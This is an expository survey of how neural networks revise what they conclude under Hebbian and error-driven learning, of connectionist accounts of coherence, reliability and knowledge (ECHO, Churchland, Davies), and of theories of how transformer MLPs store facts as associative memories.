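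Now the network learns "bird". The formula gives (1 + 3 × 2)/1 = 7 repetitions, which raise the connection from *bird* to *flies* to 8. For a penguin, *flies* now receives 8 − 2 = 6, so the network concludes that penguins fly, although the training included no penguins. Two repetitions would have been enough to produce this conclusion. *Reduction Axioms for Iterated Hebbian Learning* (Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss) gives a similar example, in which a network that repeatedly sees puffins comes to believe that penguins fly because the two birds share so many features.

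The main theorem makes it possible to work out this outcome without changing the network. If the network learns A, its conclusions from B afterwards will be

Prop( B ∪ ( Prop(A) ∩ Reach( Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B) ) ) )

where ∪ combines two sets and ∩ takes what they have in common. Reach(S) is S together with every unit that one can get to from S by following connections, whatever their weights. All the terms refer to the network as it was before learning. For the example, A is {*bird*} and B is {*bird*, *penguin*}:

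1. Prop(A) is {*bird*, *flies*} and Prop(B) is {*bird*, *penguin*}. They have *bird* in common.
2. From *bird* one can reach *flies*. Both are in Prop(A), so the part to add to B is {*bird*, *flies*}.
3. B becomes {*bird*, *penguin*, *flies*}. Propagating this in the original network changes nothing, so the answer includes *flies*.

Learning A strengthens the connections within A's pattern so much that if activity from B reaches any part of the pattern, it activates everything in the pattern downstream of that point. If the patterns for A and B never meet, learning A has no effect on B. Similarly, storing one association doesn't affect another when their keys are orthogonal.

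In logical notation, the formula becomes the last of five "reduction axioms", where T ("typically") corresponds to Prop and K corresponds to Reach.

| Axiom | What it means for the network |
|---|---|
| [φ]p ↔ p | Learning does not change which units represent a basic term |
| [φ]¬ψ ↔ ¬[φ]ψ | A "not" can move outside the update |
| [φ](ψ ∧ ρ) ↔ [φ]ψ ∧ [φ]ρ | An "and" splits into two separate questions |
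| [φ]Kψ ↔ K[φ]ψ | Learning adds no connections, so the same units remain reachable |
| [φ]Tψ ↔ T([φ]ψ ∧ (Tφ ∨ K(Tφ ∨ T[φ]ψ))) | Conclusions change as the formula above describes |

Leitgeb and the 2022 paper represent each statement as a set of units, where "and" combines two sets and "or" takes their overlap. Under this representation, the fifth axiom has the same structure as the formula. Applying the axioms repeatedly removes every [φ], which turns any claim about the updated network into a claim about the original one. In this sense, a network of this kind already contains all the information about what it would conclude after learning.

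Schultz Kisby and colleagues call this the first completeness theorem for any way of training a neural network, meaning that the axioms are enough to derive every truth about the learning. But the theorem depends on a complete set of axioms for T and K together, which they do not have. They hope to use the method to build networks that are guaranteed to keep a given conclusion through learning, which they see as relevant to AI alignment. So far, the guarantee covers only the fixed point, not the steps leading to it.

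### Can strengthening connections remove a conclusion?

Learning added a conclusion in the three-unit network, but it can also remove one, as a network from a 2022 example shows. Its *bird* unit turns on a hidden unit F, which excites *flies* with a weight of 2. A second hidden unit, G, inhibits *flies* with a weight of −2. Penguins turn on *bird* and *colouring*, a unit for black-and-white colouring. At first, the connection from *colouring* to G has a weight of −2, so G stays off and the network wrongly concludes that penguins fly.

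The network is then shown an orca, a zebra and a panda. Each turns on *colouring* and a unit of its own, which excites G strongly enough to overcome the inhibition from *colouring*. Since *colouring* and G are active together three times, the connection between them rises from −2 to 1.

| | F | G | Input to *flies* | Does it fly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, before and after | on | off | 2 | yes |
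| Penguin, before | on | off | 2 | yes |
| Penguin, after | on | on | 2 − 2 = 0 | no |

The network no longer produces the false conclusion about penguins because *colouring* now activates a unit that inhibits *flies*. It still produces the true conclusion about birds, and no connection became weaker.

This example contradicts a general claim in the same paper, that strengthening connections can only add to what a network concludes. One of the paper's two key axioms, "No Surprises", makes the same claim for basic terms, so it fails here too. Both fail because a newly active unit can inhibit others. The 2024 formula handles the example correctly, provided that zero-weight connections fill the gaps between layers. The patterns for the panda and the penguin share *colouring*, from which G is reachable, so the formula adds G to the penguin's pattern and *flies* goes off. The later paper proves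 a more limited result, that any conclusion shared by A and B survives the learning of A.

A Hebbian update can remove a conclusion, but learning A never changes what the network concludes from A. Hebb's rule strengthens only connections between units that are already on, so a unit that was off receives no more input than before. Showing this network more penguins would only have strengthened the connections behind its mistake. The correction had to come from other animals, and it came because they happened to have the same colouring, since the network received no evidence about whether penguins fly.

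Training can add a conclusion about penguins if the input supplies it, for instance by turning on *penguin* and *swims* together. But these networks represent not flying only as the absence of activity in *flies*. To learn directly from penguins that they don't fly, a network would need a separate unit for not flying that inhibits *flies*.

Hebbian learning works quite differently from AGM revision. An agent who revises by "Tweety is a bird" then believes that Tweety is a bird. Learning "bird" does not make the network believe that a bird is present, though it may draw different conclusions the next time it encounters a bird of a related kind. Hebbian learning is therefore closer to a change in the plausibility ranking than to a change in the belief set, and Schultz Kisby and colleagues describe it as a plausibility upgrade. They leave open exactly how it relates to the upgrades that logicians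 have studied.

AGM revision also removes beliefs because they conflict with new information. Nothing in the network detects a conflict, and *flies* turns off because it receives too little input. The connection from F to *flies* has not weakened, just as Ana's old city stayed in the connection weights when Hebb's rule added the new one. If something later turned G off, the network would again conclude that penguins fly.

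The difference is clearest when one change follows another. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added postulates to AGM for repeated revision. Under the first, if a later piece of news implies an earlier one, the earlier one should make no difference to the final beliefs. "Tweety is a penguin" implies "Tweety is a bird", so someone who learns that Tweety is a bird and then that Tweety is a penguin should end up with the same beliefs as someone who learned only that Tweety is a penguin. If presenting a pattern to the network counts as the second revision, the three-unit network violates this postulate, because learning "bird" changed its conclusion about penguins.

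In the example, the input turned on only *bird*, and the network turned on *flies* as a conclusion. Hebb's rule then strengthened the connection between them as if the two had been observed together. Applying the rule that birds fly therefore strengthened it, enough to override a correct exception. This differs from learning through long experience of birds, which can reasonably affect expectations about a new one, because the network had no experience of birds flying.

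### Networks trained on their errors

An error signal would allow the correction that Hebb's rule cannot make. After learning "bird", the three-unit network has connection weights to *flies* of 8 from *bird* and −2 from *penguin*. If the input is now a penguin and the target for *flies* is 0, the network outputs 1, so the error is −1. The delta rule with a learning rate of 1 then lowers both weights by 1. After three such corrections, the weights are 5 and −5. *Flies* then receives 0 for a penguin and stays off, but receives 5 for other birds and turns on.

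Nobody has yet found reduction axioms for this kind of learning. *Logical Dynamics of Neural Network Learning* (Schultz Kisby, 2024) leaves what kind of upgrade backpropagation is to future work. The Hebbian result also relies on the strong assumptions that units are either on or off, activity runs only forwards, every unit connects directly to all units in later layers, and nothing limits the growth of the connection weights. Researchers must also know beforehand which units represent what, and in a trained network they usually don't.

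Sathasivam and Wan Abdullah (2008), in *Logic Learning in Hopfield Networks*, compared two ways of putting logical rules such as "A if B and C" into a Hopfield network, a type of network with feedback. One method calculates the connection weights from the rules, and the other applies Hebb's rule to events that obey the rules. In simulations, both methods led to stable states that had the same energy and satisfied all the rules. This suggests that a network can learn logical regularities from experience through Hebb's rule, but the experiments did not examine how a network would revise a rule that turned out to be false.

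Aravanis makes the most direct attempt to apply belief revision to networks trained by backpropagation. He considers feed-forward networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and represents each network's behavior as a collection of belief sets. For example, a network whose output is 1 only when both its inputs are 1 computes "a and b". As training changes the outputs, the network moves through a series of belief sets. In earlier work, Aravanis modelled these changes with the amnesic operations of full-meet revision and contraction. He now shows that operations satisfying Darwiche and Pearl's postulates can model them too. One of these is lexicographic revision, which ranks every world that fits the new information above every world that doesn't and otherwise keeps the old order.

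This result is weaker than it may appear, because AGM operations can turn any consistent belief set into any other. Contracting by a sentence that is false in only one possible world adds that world to the ones the agent considers possible. Repeating this for every world that the new belief set allows, then revising by a sentence that is true in exactly those worlds, gives the new set. The same kind of description would therefore fit a network changed at random. It also requires knowing the result of each step before choosing the sentences that produce it, whereas the reduction axioms can be used with the network's present state to predict the result of learning.

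Aravanis also formulates a more substantive condition for gradual change. It requires each belief set in a series to be closer to the final one than those before it, meaning that no new disagreement with the final set ever appears. Real training may not satisfy this condition. Saxe and colleagues' analysis predicts temporary false beliefs, which would violate the condition if they were strong enough to change a binary output.

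## What do these models explain about coherence, justification and knowledge?

A logic of learning can be used to predict which conclusions a network will draw, but not to determine whether the network has good reason to draw them. That question belongs to epistemology, the study of when to accept a claim, what justifies a belief and what turns a belief into knowledge. Since the 1980s, several philosophers have tried to answer such questions using neural networks.

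### Acceptance as a competition

Evidence usually supports rival hypotheses to different degrees, yet people often accept one and reject the others. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), the philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed how "winner-take-all" networks might explain this. Each hypothesis has its own unit, and the units inhibit one another. A unit with slightly more support weakens its rivals more than they weaken it, so they inhibit it less, and the gap grows until only one unit is active. When the linear memory gave Lisbon 1 and Madrid 0.6 as Ana's city, someone still had to compare the two numbers, whereas a winner-take-all network would leave only the Lisbon unit active.

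Competition alone is a poor guide to what to accept, because the least bad of several weak hypotheses still wins. It also takes the support for each hypothesis as given, although much of that support may come from other hypotheses. In *Connectionism and epistemology*, Thagard (1989) answered some of Goldman's questions with ECHO, a model in which hypotheses can support each other.

### How ECHO weighs hypotheses

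In *Explanatory coherence*, Thagard (1989) proposed that people should accept a hypothesis if it coheres better than its competitors with everything else, where coherence comes mainly from explanation. The program ECHO implements this theory as a network with one unit for each proposition. It builds the links from statements the modeller types in, such as "H1 and H2 together explain E1".

| Relation between propositions | Link between their units |
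|---|---|
| One helps to explain the other | Excitatory, but weaker if the explanation needs several hypotheses |
| Both belong to the same explanation | Excitatory, and weaker in the same way |
| They give analogous explanations of analogous things | Excitatory |
| They contradict each other | Inhibitory |
| They offer separate explanations of the same thing | Inhibitory |

A proposition that reports an observation also has an excitatory link to a special evidence unit, whose activation is always 1. The other units start at 0 and can move between −1 (complete rejection) and 1 (complete acceptance). Every link has the same strength in both directions, as in a Hopfield network. A unit's net input is net_j = Σ_i w_ij·a_i, and on each cycle all the units update at once:

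a_j(t+1) = (1 − θ)·a_j(t) + net_j·(1 − a_j(t)) if net_j is positive

a_j(t+1) = (1 − θ)·a_j(t) + net_j·(a_j(t) + 1) otherwise

The decay rate θ makes a unit's activation fade without support. The net input pushes the activation towards 1 or −1, with less effect as it nears either limit. *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) gives the standard settings as 0.04 for excitatory links, −0.06 for inhibitory links and 0.05 for decay.

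Thagard's scientific cases include the dispute between Antoine Lavoisier and the phlogiston theorists. They held that burning things release phlogiston, while Lavoisier held that burning things combine with oxygen. A much smaller version of the case needs only two observations, that things burn and that metals gain weight when strongly heated in air. Both theories explain burning, but only oxygen explains the gain in weight. The two theories compete, so an inhibitory link joins them. With Thagard's settings, the activations change as follows:

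| Unit | 10 cycles | 20 cycles | 45 cycles | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things burn | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Metals gain weight | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Oxygen | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Phlogiston | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.17 |

Phlogiston gains a little activation at first because it explains burning. As oxygen becomes more active, it inhibits phlogiston enough to outweigh that support, and ECHO eventually rejects phlogiston.

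One chemist tried to save the phlogiston theory by suggesting that phlogiston had negative weight. In ECHO, phlogiston and negative weight would then explain the gain in weight together, so the links for this explanation have half the usual strength. The new hypothesis also competes with oxygen. The network settles with activations of 0.60 for oxygen, −0.20 for phlogiston and −0.37 for negative weight, which leaves phlogiston slightly lower than before the hypothesis was added. This fits the common view that scientists should distrust assumptions added only to protect a theory.

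An ECHO network is not guaranteed to settle, because activation can circulate and make the units oscillate. For most of his major examples, Thagard did 1,000 runs with different settings and found that ECHO performed well as long as excitation was low compared with inhibition.

Choosing the theory that won is easier than explaining why chemists changed their minds. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* argues that no theory of scientific method has explained the Chemical Revolution as most philosophers of science understand it. In ECHO, the modeller decides which observations to include and which hypotheses explain them, so hindsight can easily affect the result. A phlogiston theorist of the 1780s might have made different choices.

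ECHO doesn't learn these links, either. The example shows how a network could settle on a coherent set of beliefs once its links encoded which propositions explain which, but not how it could acquire those links. Using Hebb's rule to learn them would be risky, because it would strengthen the link between any two propositions that the network accepted together, whether or not one explained the other.

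ECHO also has the separate beliefs that Ramsey and colleagues thought distributed networks lacked, because each of its units stands for a proposition. Ranney and Schank treat each unit's activation as a prediction of how believable people will find its proposition. No single unit's activation can be read this way in a distributed network, and Thagard acknowledges that distributed representations cause problems for Goldman's project. To measure how coherent a language model's beliefs are, researchers have to work from its answers or from patterns across many units.

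#### ECHO and probability

Many philosophers would object that beliefs should follow the rules of probability, which ECHO's activations don't. Thagard replies that people seldom have the necessary probabilities. His largest ECHO network, which compares Copernicus with Ptolemy, contains 143 propositions. He estimated that a probabilistic network for the same case would need 45,348 conditional probabilities (how likely one thing is, given others), and that only 469 of them could come directly from ECHO's links.

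ECHO avoids this work by making crude assumptions. It normally treats two explanations of the same thing as rivals, even when both could be true. For example, a meteorite and a fall in sea level might both have helped to kill the dinosaurs. Thagard argues that scientists treat these explanations as conflicting, but this supports ECHO more as a description of how scientists reason than as advice on how they should. He accepts that calculating with probabilities may be better when there are few variables and the numbers are known.

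### Coherent stories that are false

An old objection to coherence as a test of belief is that a false story can be perfectly coherent. Suppose someone believes that a secret society exists, that it controls the newspapers and that the newspapers hide its activities. The first claim explains the other two, and the second helps to explain the third. If ECHO treats these as three separate explanations, it joins each pair of claims with an excitatory link of 0.04.

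With no evidence, all three units stay at zero if they start there. But if each starts even slightly above zero, they excite one another until they settle at 0.375. They also settle there if an observation supports the story for a while and the modeller then removes it as a mistake, so the network continues to accept a story that no longer has any evidence. Resetting the units to zero would solve the problem, but people can't reset their beliefs this way.

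Thagard's main protection against such stories is "data priority", the principle that observations have some acceptability of their own. This is why ECHO has an evidence unit. He thinks experience has shown observations to be very likely true, but he doesn't consider them beyond doubt, and ECHO can reject one that fits badly with everything else.

Data priority helps only if the observations are accurate. In the phlogiston example, suppose the modeller replaces the gain in weight with a false report that metals lose weight, which phlogiston explains and oxygen does not. The ranking of the two theories then reverses, with phlogiston at 0.51 and oxygen at −0.17. ECHO can find the hypothesis that best fits the reports, but whether the reports should be trusted depends on how they were produced.

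Thagard wants his theory to give advice as well as describe reasoning. According to *The General Approach*, a summary of his replies to critics, he calls it "biscriptive", meaning that it describes how people reason when they reason in the best ways available to them. To show that coherent reasoning is good reasoning, he would need some evidence that it tends to produce true beliefs.

### Reliability and the face networks

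Reliabilism makes the tendency to produce true beliefs central to justification. In Goldman's version, a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable process. Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman, in *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism*, explain that a process's reliability is the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true, so a process that produces 80 true beliefs out of 100 is 80 per cent reliable.

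This idea applies easily to a trained network whose outputs are right or wrong. Reliability is a property of how the network responds to inputs, so one can measure it by giving the network new inputs and counting the correct answers, without knowing anything about its hidden units. This is an advantage over coherence, which requires someone to say what the network's propositions are.

The philosopher Paul Churchland wanted a reliabilism that did not depend on truth, because truth belongs to propositions and he thought much knowledge is not propositional. Each input to a network produces a pattern of activation in its hidden layer, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each hidden unit. Churchland said the network has "representational success" if the distances between these points match similarities between things in the world, as distances on a street map match distances between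 places. He defined reliability as a tendency to produce patterns that succeed in this sense.

Guarini and colleagues tested this idea with networks that classified photographs of faces as male or female. Each had 5,824 input units (one for every pixel), 60 hidden units and one output unit. They divided 89 photographs into groups of 44 and 45, trained one network on each group and tested it on the other. Both classified about 89 per cent of the new faces correctly, but there were important differences in which faces produced similar patterns of activity in their hidden units. Two networks trained on all 89 photographs classified every face correctly, and their hidden patterns could still differ.

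They conclude that people can judge a network's reliability without knowing whether its hidden layer is an accurate map. If two networks classify new faces equally well, we would call them equally reliable, whatever the distances between their hidden patterns. Those distances also depend on the measure used. Two faces may be close together on a straight-line measure but far apart on another, and nothing about the faces makes one measure correct. A street map, by contrast, has a preferred measure, and a driver whose map shows an exit 10 kilometres away when it is only 100 metres away will probably miss it.

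The argument separates what reliability is from what explains it. An accurate map may explain why a network is reliable, but Churchland also used the map to define reliability. If several maps work equally well, even the explanation is weaker, because we can say only that the network found one of them.

The experiment used only about 45 test faces, so each network's true accuracy could easily be several percentage points higher or lower than the measured 89 per cent. The networks had already seen the photographs on which they scored perfectly, so they could have memorised them. But the argument doesn't depend much on these figures, because it mainly concerns what we would say about two networks that really were equally accurate.

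A behavioural measure of reliability depends on which inputs one tests. Budding describes a network that classified pictures of horses correctly because all the horse pictures in its training set contained a watermark. The network also did well on the test pictures, which came from the same collection, but it could have done badly on horses without watermarks. A test score doesn't settle which range of inputs matters for justification. Looking inside the network may show which inputs it will be unreliable on.

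### Knowledge as a learned map

Churchland's view of knowledge involves much more than reliability. In *Brainwork*, McCauley (1993) explains that on this view, an organism's knowledge consists of all the connection strengths between its neurons. Training these connections divides the space of activation patterns into regions, which correspond roughly to concepts. Each region has a prototype, a pattern for a typical member, and the organism understands something new by producing a pattern near one of the prototypes.

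For example, suppose a network has only two hidden units, and its prototypes are (0.8, 0.2) for birds and (0.2, 0.8) for fish. A penguin produces the pattern (0.6, 0.5), which is about 0.36 from the bird prototype and 0.5 from the fish prototype, so the network classifies the penguin as a bird, though not a typical one. It does this without a definition of "bird" or the sentence "Penguins are birds."

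On this account, two people can share a concept even if their brains have very different connection strengths, as long as those strengths divide the space in similar ways. They will react similarly to familiar things, but they may learn differently from a new experience because their connection strengths differ. Churchland therefore thought that explaining how concepts change requires looking at connection strengths as well as the concepts themselves.

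In *Churchland on Connectionism*, Laakso and Cottrell (2006) find a common pattern in Churchland's arguments. He claims that an area of philosophy is in trouble because it takes propositions and logical inferences as its basic subject matter, and he then redescribes the area in connectionist terms. In epistemology, his target is the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which explains little about skills or about what infants and animals know. The map account treats all of these in the same way as adult human knowledge.

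But the account makes it harder to distinguish knowledge from error. Connection strengths also hold an organism's mistakes, and a network can have well-organised concepts while wrongly classing whales as fish. Churchland needs representational success to make this distinction, so the criticism by Guarini and colleagues is important. He also suggested that the main aim of thinking may be ever finer control of behaviour, and that truth may be a less important goal. Researchers can measure fine control in an animal, but someone can control their behaviour very well while holding false beliefs about matters that never affect it.

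### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something, such as play chess, from knowing that something is so, such as that Sussex is an English county. He argued that skill usually comes before rules. A witty person can make good jokes without being able to state rules for making them, and people spoke languages long before anyone wrote down their grammar.

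Networks suggest the stronger claim that knowing-that is a kind of knowing-how. The network that Ramsey and colleagues trained on facts about animals stores "fish have gills" only as part of its ability to give the right outputs. If its connection weights hold all that it knows, one could say that knowing a fact is just knowing how to answer questions about it, sort things by it and act on it. This fits the idea that a stored belief is a readiness to produce an active one.

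*Deep Learning and Knowledge (2024)* gives a reason to resist such a reduction. It argues that deep networks have know-how but generally lack "knowledge with a rationale", because people can't see how the networks reach their answers. Being able to play chess is know-how, and a child can show it by playing a game. Knowledge with a rationale is what an astronomer in 1750 would have needed to claim that Newton's theory was correct, since he would have had to justify the claim with observations, experiments and calculations.

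A rationale can show where a generalisation will fail. People in the ancient world had seen day and night alternate within every 24 hours. A learner that relied only on their observations would have expected the same everywhere, but the pattern breaks down near the poles. An astronomer who knows how the Earth rotates can predict this without going there. More examples of the same kind would not have helped the learner, since hardly anyone lived where the rule fails.

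A defender of the reduction can reply that giving reasons is also a skill, and that language models have it to some degree because they can justify an answer when asked. If the justification is a mathematical proof, others can check it regardless of how the model found it. In most other cases, it also matters whether the stated reasons helped produce the model's answer. If an astronomer only guessed something and later invented a good argument for it, he didn't know it when he guessed. A defender of the reduction therefore has to specify which skills are needed and how they must be connected, and testing answers alone can't establish that connection.

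### Tacit knowledge

Martin Davies's account makes tacit knowledge depend on a system's internal connections, because it requires inferences of the same kind to have a common cause. Suppose two networks both answer "Paris" when asked in three different ways where the Eiffel Tower is. One uses a single mechanism for all three questions, while the other has memorised three separate answers. Disabling the common mechanism would spoil all three answers, but disabling one memorised answer would leave the other two intact. On Davies's account, only the first network could have tacit knowledge of where the tower is.

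The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many sets of rules can fit the same behaviour, so it is unclear what it means to say that a speaker tacitly follows one of them. Davies's condition gives an answer, because a change inside the system can distinguish rules that produce the same behaviour.

Davies also requires the inputs and outputs to have meanings, and inputs of the same kind to share some property that activates the common cause. He thought distributed networks failed the last requirement because their patterns change with context, as in Smolensky's coffee example.

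Budding argues that for language models, it is enough for inputs with similar meanings to have similar vectors. This seems reasonable, but similar vectors don't guarantee a common cause, since a network may treat them quite differently. Most of the support for her view has to come from experiments that change a model's internal state. In the experiments she cites, changing how an early language model completed one sentence about a fact usually changed its answers to paraphrases too, and mostly didn't change its answers about other facts. She considers this evidence preliminary because the changes sometimes failed to spread or affected unrelated answers, and because a fact may be stored across several layers.

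A model may meet all of Davies's conditions and still lack knowledge in the ordinary sense. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model may consistently answer "Rome" through a single mechanism. It would then meet Davies's conditions, but its answer would be false. A common cause shows that a network handles a fact in a unified way. To count as knowledge, the result must also be true and, for a reliabilist, come from a reliable process.

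Tacit knowledge may also fall short of belief. A speaker can use a rule of grammar to form sentences without being aware of the rule or able to use it for anything else, whereas a person can use a belief in many kinds of reasoning. Budding leaves open whether these states count as knowledge in any stronger sense.

### Can experiments settle what knowledge is?

Bealer (1987), in *The Boundary Between Philosophy and Cognitive Science*, objects to using scientific models to answer such questions. His targets were Goldman and Patricia Churchland, who, like Paul Churchland, brought neuroscience and network models into epistemology. He argues that answers to basic philosophical questions are necessary if they are true. For example, if knowledge is justified true belief, it is impossible for someone to have a justified true belief without knowledge.

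In a standard example, someone looks at a clock that has always kept good time, and it shows three o'clock. It is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person has a true belief and good reason for it, yet most philosophers would say that they don't know the time. Imagining the case is enough to reach that conclusion, and training a network or scanning a brain wouldn't help.

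Science discovers some necessary truths, such as that water is H2O, but Bealer argues that philosophical questions are different. Our concept of water doesn't settle what water is made of, so we need chemistry to find out. He thinks concepts such as knowledge, belief and truth leave nothing comparable for science to discover. He holds that our intuitions about imagined cases are reliable for these concepts, at least after careful criticism, so empirical science is never essential to understanding them.

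In McCauley's presentation of Paul Churchland's work, naturalists start from the idea that folk psychology is a theory and could be wrong. Our intuitions about knowledge reflect what that theory implies, just as an eighteenth-century chemist's intuitions about phlogiston reflected his. Naturalists still want to ask how people ought to reason, not just describe how they do, but they expect that science may change the concepts people use to ask this. They think epistemology will stagnate if it is kept separate from science.

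The work on networks gives some support to each side. Guarini and colleagues' separation of reliability from representational success depends on a judgment about four imagined networks, two accurate and two inaccurate, which is much closer to Bealer's method than to an experiment. Davies's condition for tacit knowledge also comes from philosophical argument, but finding out whether a language model meets it requires experiments. Even if Bealer is right about how to analyse our concept of knowledge, we can't determine by analysis whether a particular network has knowledge, or whether a different concept would explain its behaviour better.

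## Do transformers store facts as Hebbian memories?

Researchers looking for where a language model stores facts have focused mainly on its feed-forward layers, or MLPs. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues described these layers as key-value memories. On their account, a hidden unit's incoming weights act as a key, because the unit becomes active when a token's vector resembles them. Its outgoing weights act as a value, which the active unit adds to the token's vector. In 2023, Alberto Bietti and colleagues treated a transformer's weight matrices more generally as sums of outer products of nearly orthogonal vectors, which is Hebbian storage. In 2024, Nichani, Lee and Bietti showed in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that shallow transformers can combine such memories to store facts almost as efficiently as possible.

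### Margins and capacity

Garcia and colleagues take this approach further by setting an MLP's connection weights directly from a list of facts, without training, and working out how many facts it can hold. Their "fact set" assigns a value to every key. The MLP stores a fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other value, which corresponds to a language model giving the right token the highest probability.

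The decoding margin is the difference between the right value's dot product and a rival's. When Ana's cue gave Lisbon 1 and Madrid 0.6, the margin was 0.4. An MLP stores the whole fact set only if its smallest margin is above zero. Each margin is the sum of signal and cross-talk, so a good memory must keep different keys from overlapping.

Hidden units can reduce the overlap between keys. In the simplest of these constructions, each hidden unit multiplies two randomly weighted sums of the input, which turns a key k into a hidden pattern φ(k). The output connections store the sum of the outer products of each value with its key's pattern. When the input is z, the memory scales each stored value by φ(k)·φ(z), a similarity measure called a kernel. With enough hidden units, this kernel is close to the square of the original dot product, (k·z)². The keys for Ana and her brother overlap by 0.6,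 which the kernel reduces to 0.36. Ana's cue would then give Lisbon a weight of 1 and Madrid a weight of 0.36, a margin of 0.64.

For random keys and values, the smallest margin satisfies

γ_min ≥ 1 − C·√(F·log F / (m·d))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of hidden units, d the length of a token's vector and C a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is cross-talk. The margin stays positive as long as F·log F is small enough compared with m·d, and the number of parameters W is proportional to m·d. The capacity is therefore F = Θ(W / log W), which means that the number of facts grows in proportion to W / log W.

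A counting argument shows that no network can beat this rate. If each of F keys can have any of F values, there are F^F possible fact sets. A network with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) settings, so bW must be at least F·log₂ F. A network that can store any set of 1,000 such facts therefore needs about 10,000 bits. Garcia and colleagues' construction matches this limit in parameter count but uses more bits than necessary by a logarithmic factor.

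Their most efficient version stores the same number of facts with 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the construction by Nichani and colleagues. It still needs about 6 to 10 times more parameters than an MLP trained by gradient descent, so training produces a more efficient arrangement than their formulas do.

#### Why a margin just above zero isn't enough

In a transformer, attention mixes vectors from several tokens into the MLP's input, so the input seldom matches a stored key exactly. If the correct answer leads by only a small margin, the mismatch may be enough to change the output. After the delta rule moved Ana to Rome, her brother's key, (0.6, 0.8), gave Madrid 0.64 and Rome 0.6. If the input were (0.65, 0.76) instead, Rome would get 0.65 and Madrid about 0.61, so the network would wrongly output Rome for her brother.

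Garcia and colleagues measured this effect by hiding a key among irrelevant tokens. They trained attention to find the key, froze it, and attached MLPs of different widths already trained with gradient descent on 2,048 facts. An MLP on its own recalled every fact as soon as its smallest margin rose above zero, but the combined network became fully accurate only when that margin was well above zero. Their capacity result for a whole transformer block therefore assumes a limit on the noise from attention, which gets stricter as the number of facts grows. In their experiments, noise also increased with the number of irrelevant tokens.

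Attention can store facts too. Garcia and colleagues trained transformers around a fixed MLP, then swapped in an MLP with new facts. The transformers held about 2 to 8 times as many facts when tested on the training set as when tested on the new facts, apparently because attention had memorised part of the training set. To make the network rely on the MLP alone, they had to remove one residual connection and freeze some of attention's connection weights. The division of labour in which attention forms the query and the MLP returns the fact was therefore partly a result of their design.

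### Is every MLP a Hebbian memory?

The title *MLPs are Hebbians* refers to a theorem that any MLP is exactly a Hebbian memory after "whitening", a step that removes the correlations between hidden units and puts them all on the same scale. Let B be the output connection weights, so that MLP(z) = B·φ(z). Take any F inputs x_i, let y_i be the MLP's own output for each, and let S be the average of φ(x_i)·φ(x_i)ᵀ. The proof takes two lines:

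(1/F) Σ y_i·φ(x_i)ᵀ = B·(1/F) Σ φ(x_i)·φ(x_i)ᵀ = B·S

(B·S)·S⁻¹·φ(z) = B·φ(z) = MLP(z)

The left side of the first line is Hebbian storage, a sum of outer products of outputs and hidden patterns. Whitening multiplies it by S⁻¹, which cancels S and leaves the original MLP. The only condition is that S is invertible, which requires at least as many examples as hidden units.

The theorem is therefore an identity that holds for any linear readout of features, even if B contained random numbers or the examples had nothing to do with the network's training. The "values" in the memory are whatever the network outputs, including its mistakes. The theorem supports the claim that an MLP's knowledge can take the form of Hebbian storage, but it doesn't explain how training produced the connection weights or show that a language model uses these particular patterns as cues and answers.

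Whitening also makes corrections that Hebb's rule cannot. Suppose a memory with no hidden units stores Rome for Ana and Madrid for her brother. Whitening the Hebbian sum gives the connection from the second input unit to Rome a weight of −0.75, the same value that repeated delta-rule writes produced earlier. In general, if the stored values are the right answers, whitening gives the connection weights with the smallest total squared error. The delta rule approaches the same weights through many small corrections. So the most efficient of the constructed memories are Hebbian in form, but Hebb's rule alone would not produce them.

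The capacity results are more informative than the identity because they could have failed for the vectors real models use, which are more clustered than random ones. Garcia and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of an MLP in the middle of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and built their own memories to store up to 16,384 of these pairs. The number of parameters they needed grew at about the predicted rate. This makes it plausible that a language model could use such a memory, but they did not examine whether Qwen's own MLP works this way.

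### What the first steps of training do

Gradient descent can resemble Hebb's rule at the start of training. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that has to find a marked token in a sequence and return the answer paired with it. The token vectors are random and fixed, and the trainable weights start at zero.

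In the version without an MLP, each training step adds the outer product of an error vector and the vector that attention supplies to the output weights. An untrained model gives every answer the same probability, so its error is the vector for the right answer minus a small, equal share of every answer vector. If the vocabulary is large, this error is almost the same as the vector for the right answer, and the first update is almost the one Hebb's rule would make.

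At this stage, attention weights every token in the sequence equally, so the key is an average over all of them. A second step trains attention to pick out the marked token, and a third stores the answer again with a key that contains less of the other tokens. The first step is kept small so that the model's predictions are still close to uniform at the third, which makes that update nearly Hebbian too. As training continues and the predictions improve, the errors shrink and the updates stop resembling Hebbian learning.

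Vural and colleagues found that efficient storage makes learning harder. Shorter token vectors overlap more, which lets the network store more facts per parameter, but it then needs more training examples. Longer sequences increase the difficulty. The network can reach the best capacity with the minimum number of examples only when sequences are short.

### Facts inside the subject's vector

These models keep their token vectors fixed, so they have to store facts in the weights that connect those vectors. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when a model can also learn its token vectors, it stores the facts in those vectors.

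Suppose a model has to store Ana's city, occupation and language. Her vector could be a combination of the vectors for Lisbon, architect and Portuguese. The MLP would only need to select the part that answers the question. It could do this by using a large negative input to keep the hidden units for the other two relations at zero. The same MLP would work for every subject, since it would hold no facts about any of them.

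Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a vector length and an MLP width proportional to R·log N are enough to store the facts for N subjects and R relations. The total number of parameters is similar to that of earlier constructions, because every subject needs a vector long enough to hold its facts. But looking up a vector takes much less computation than passing it through a very wide MLP.

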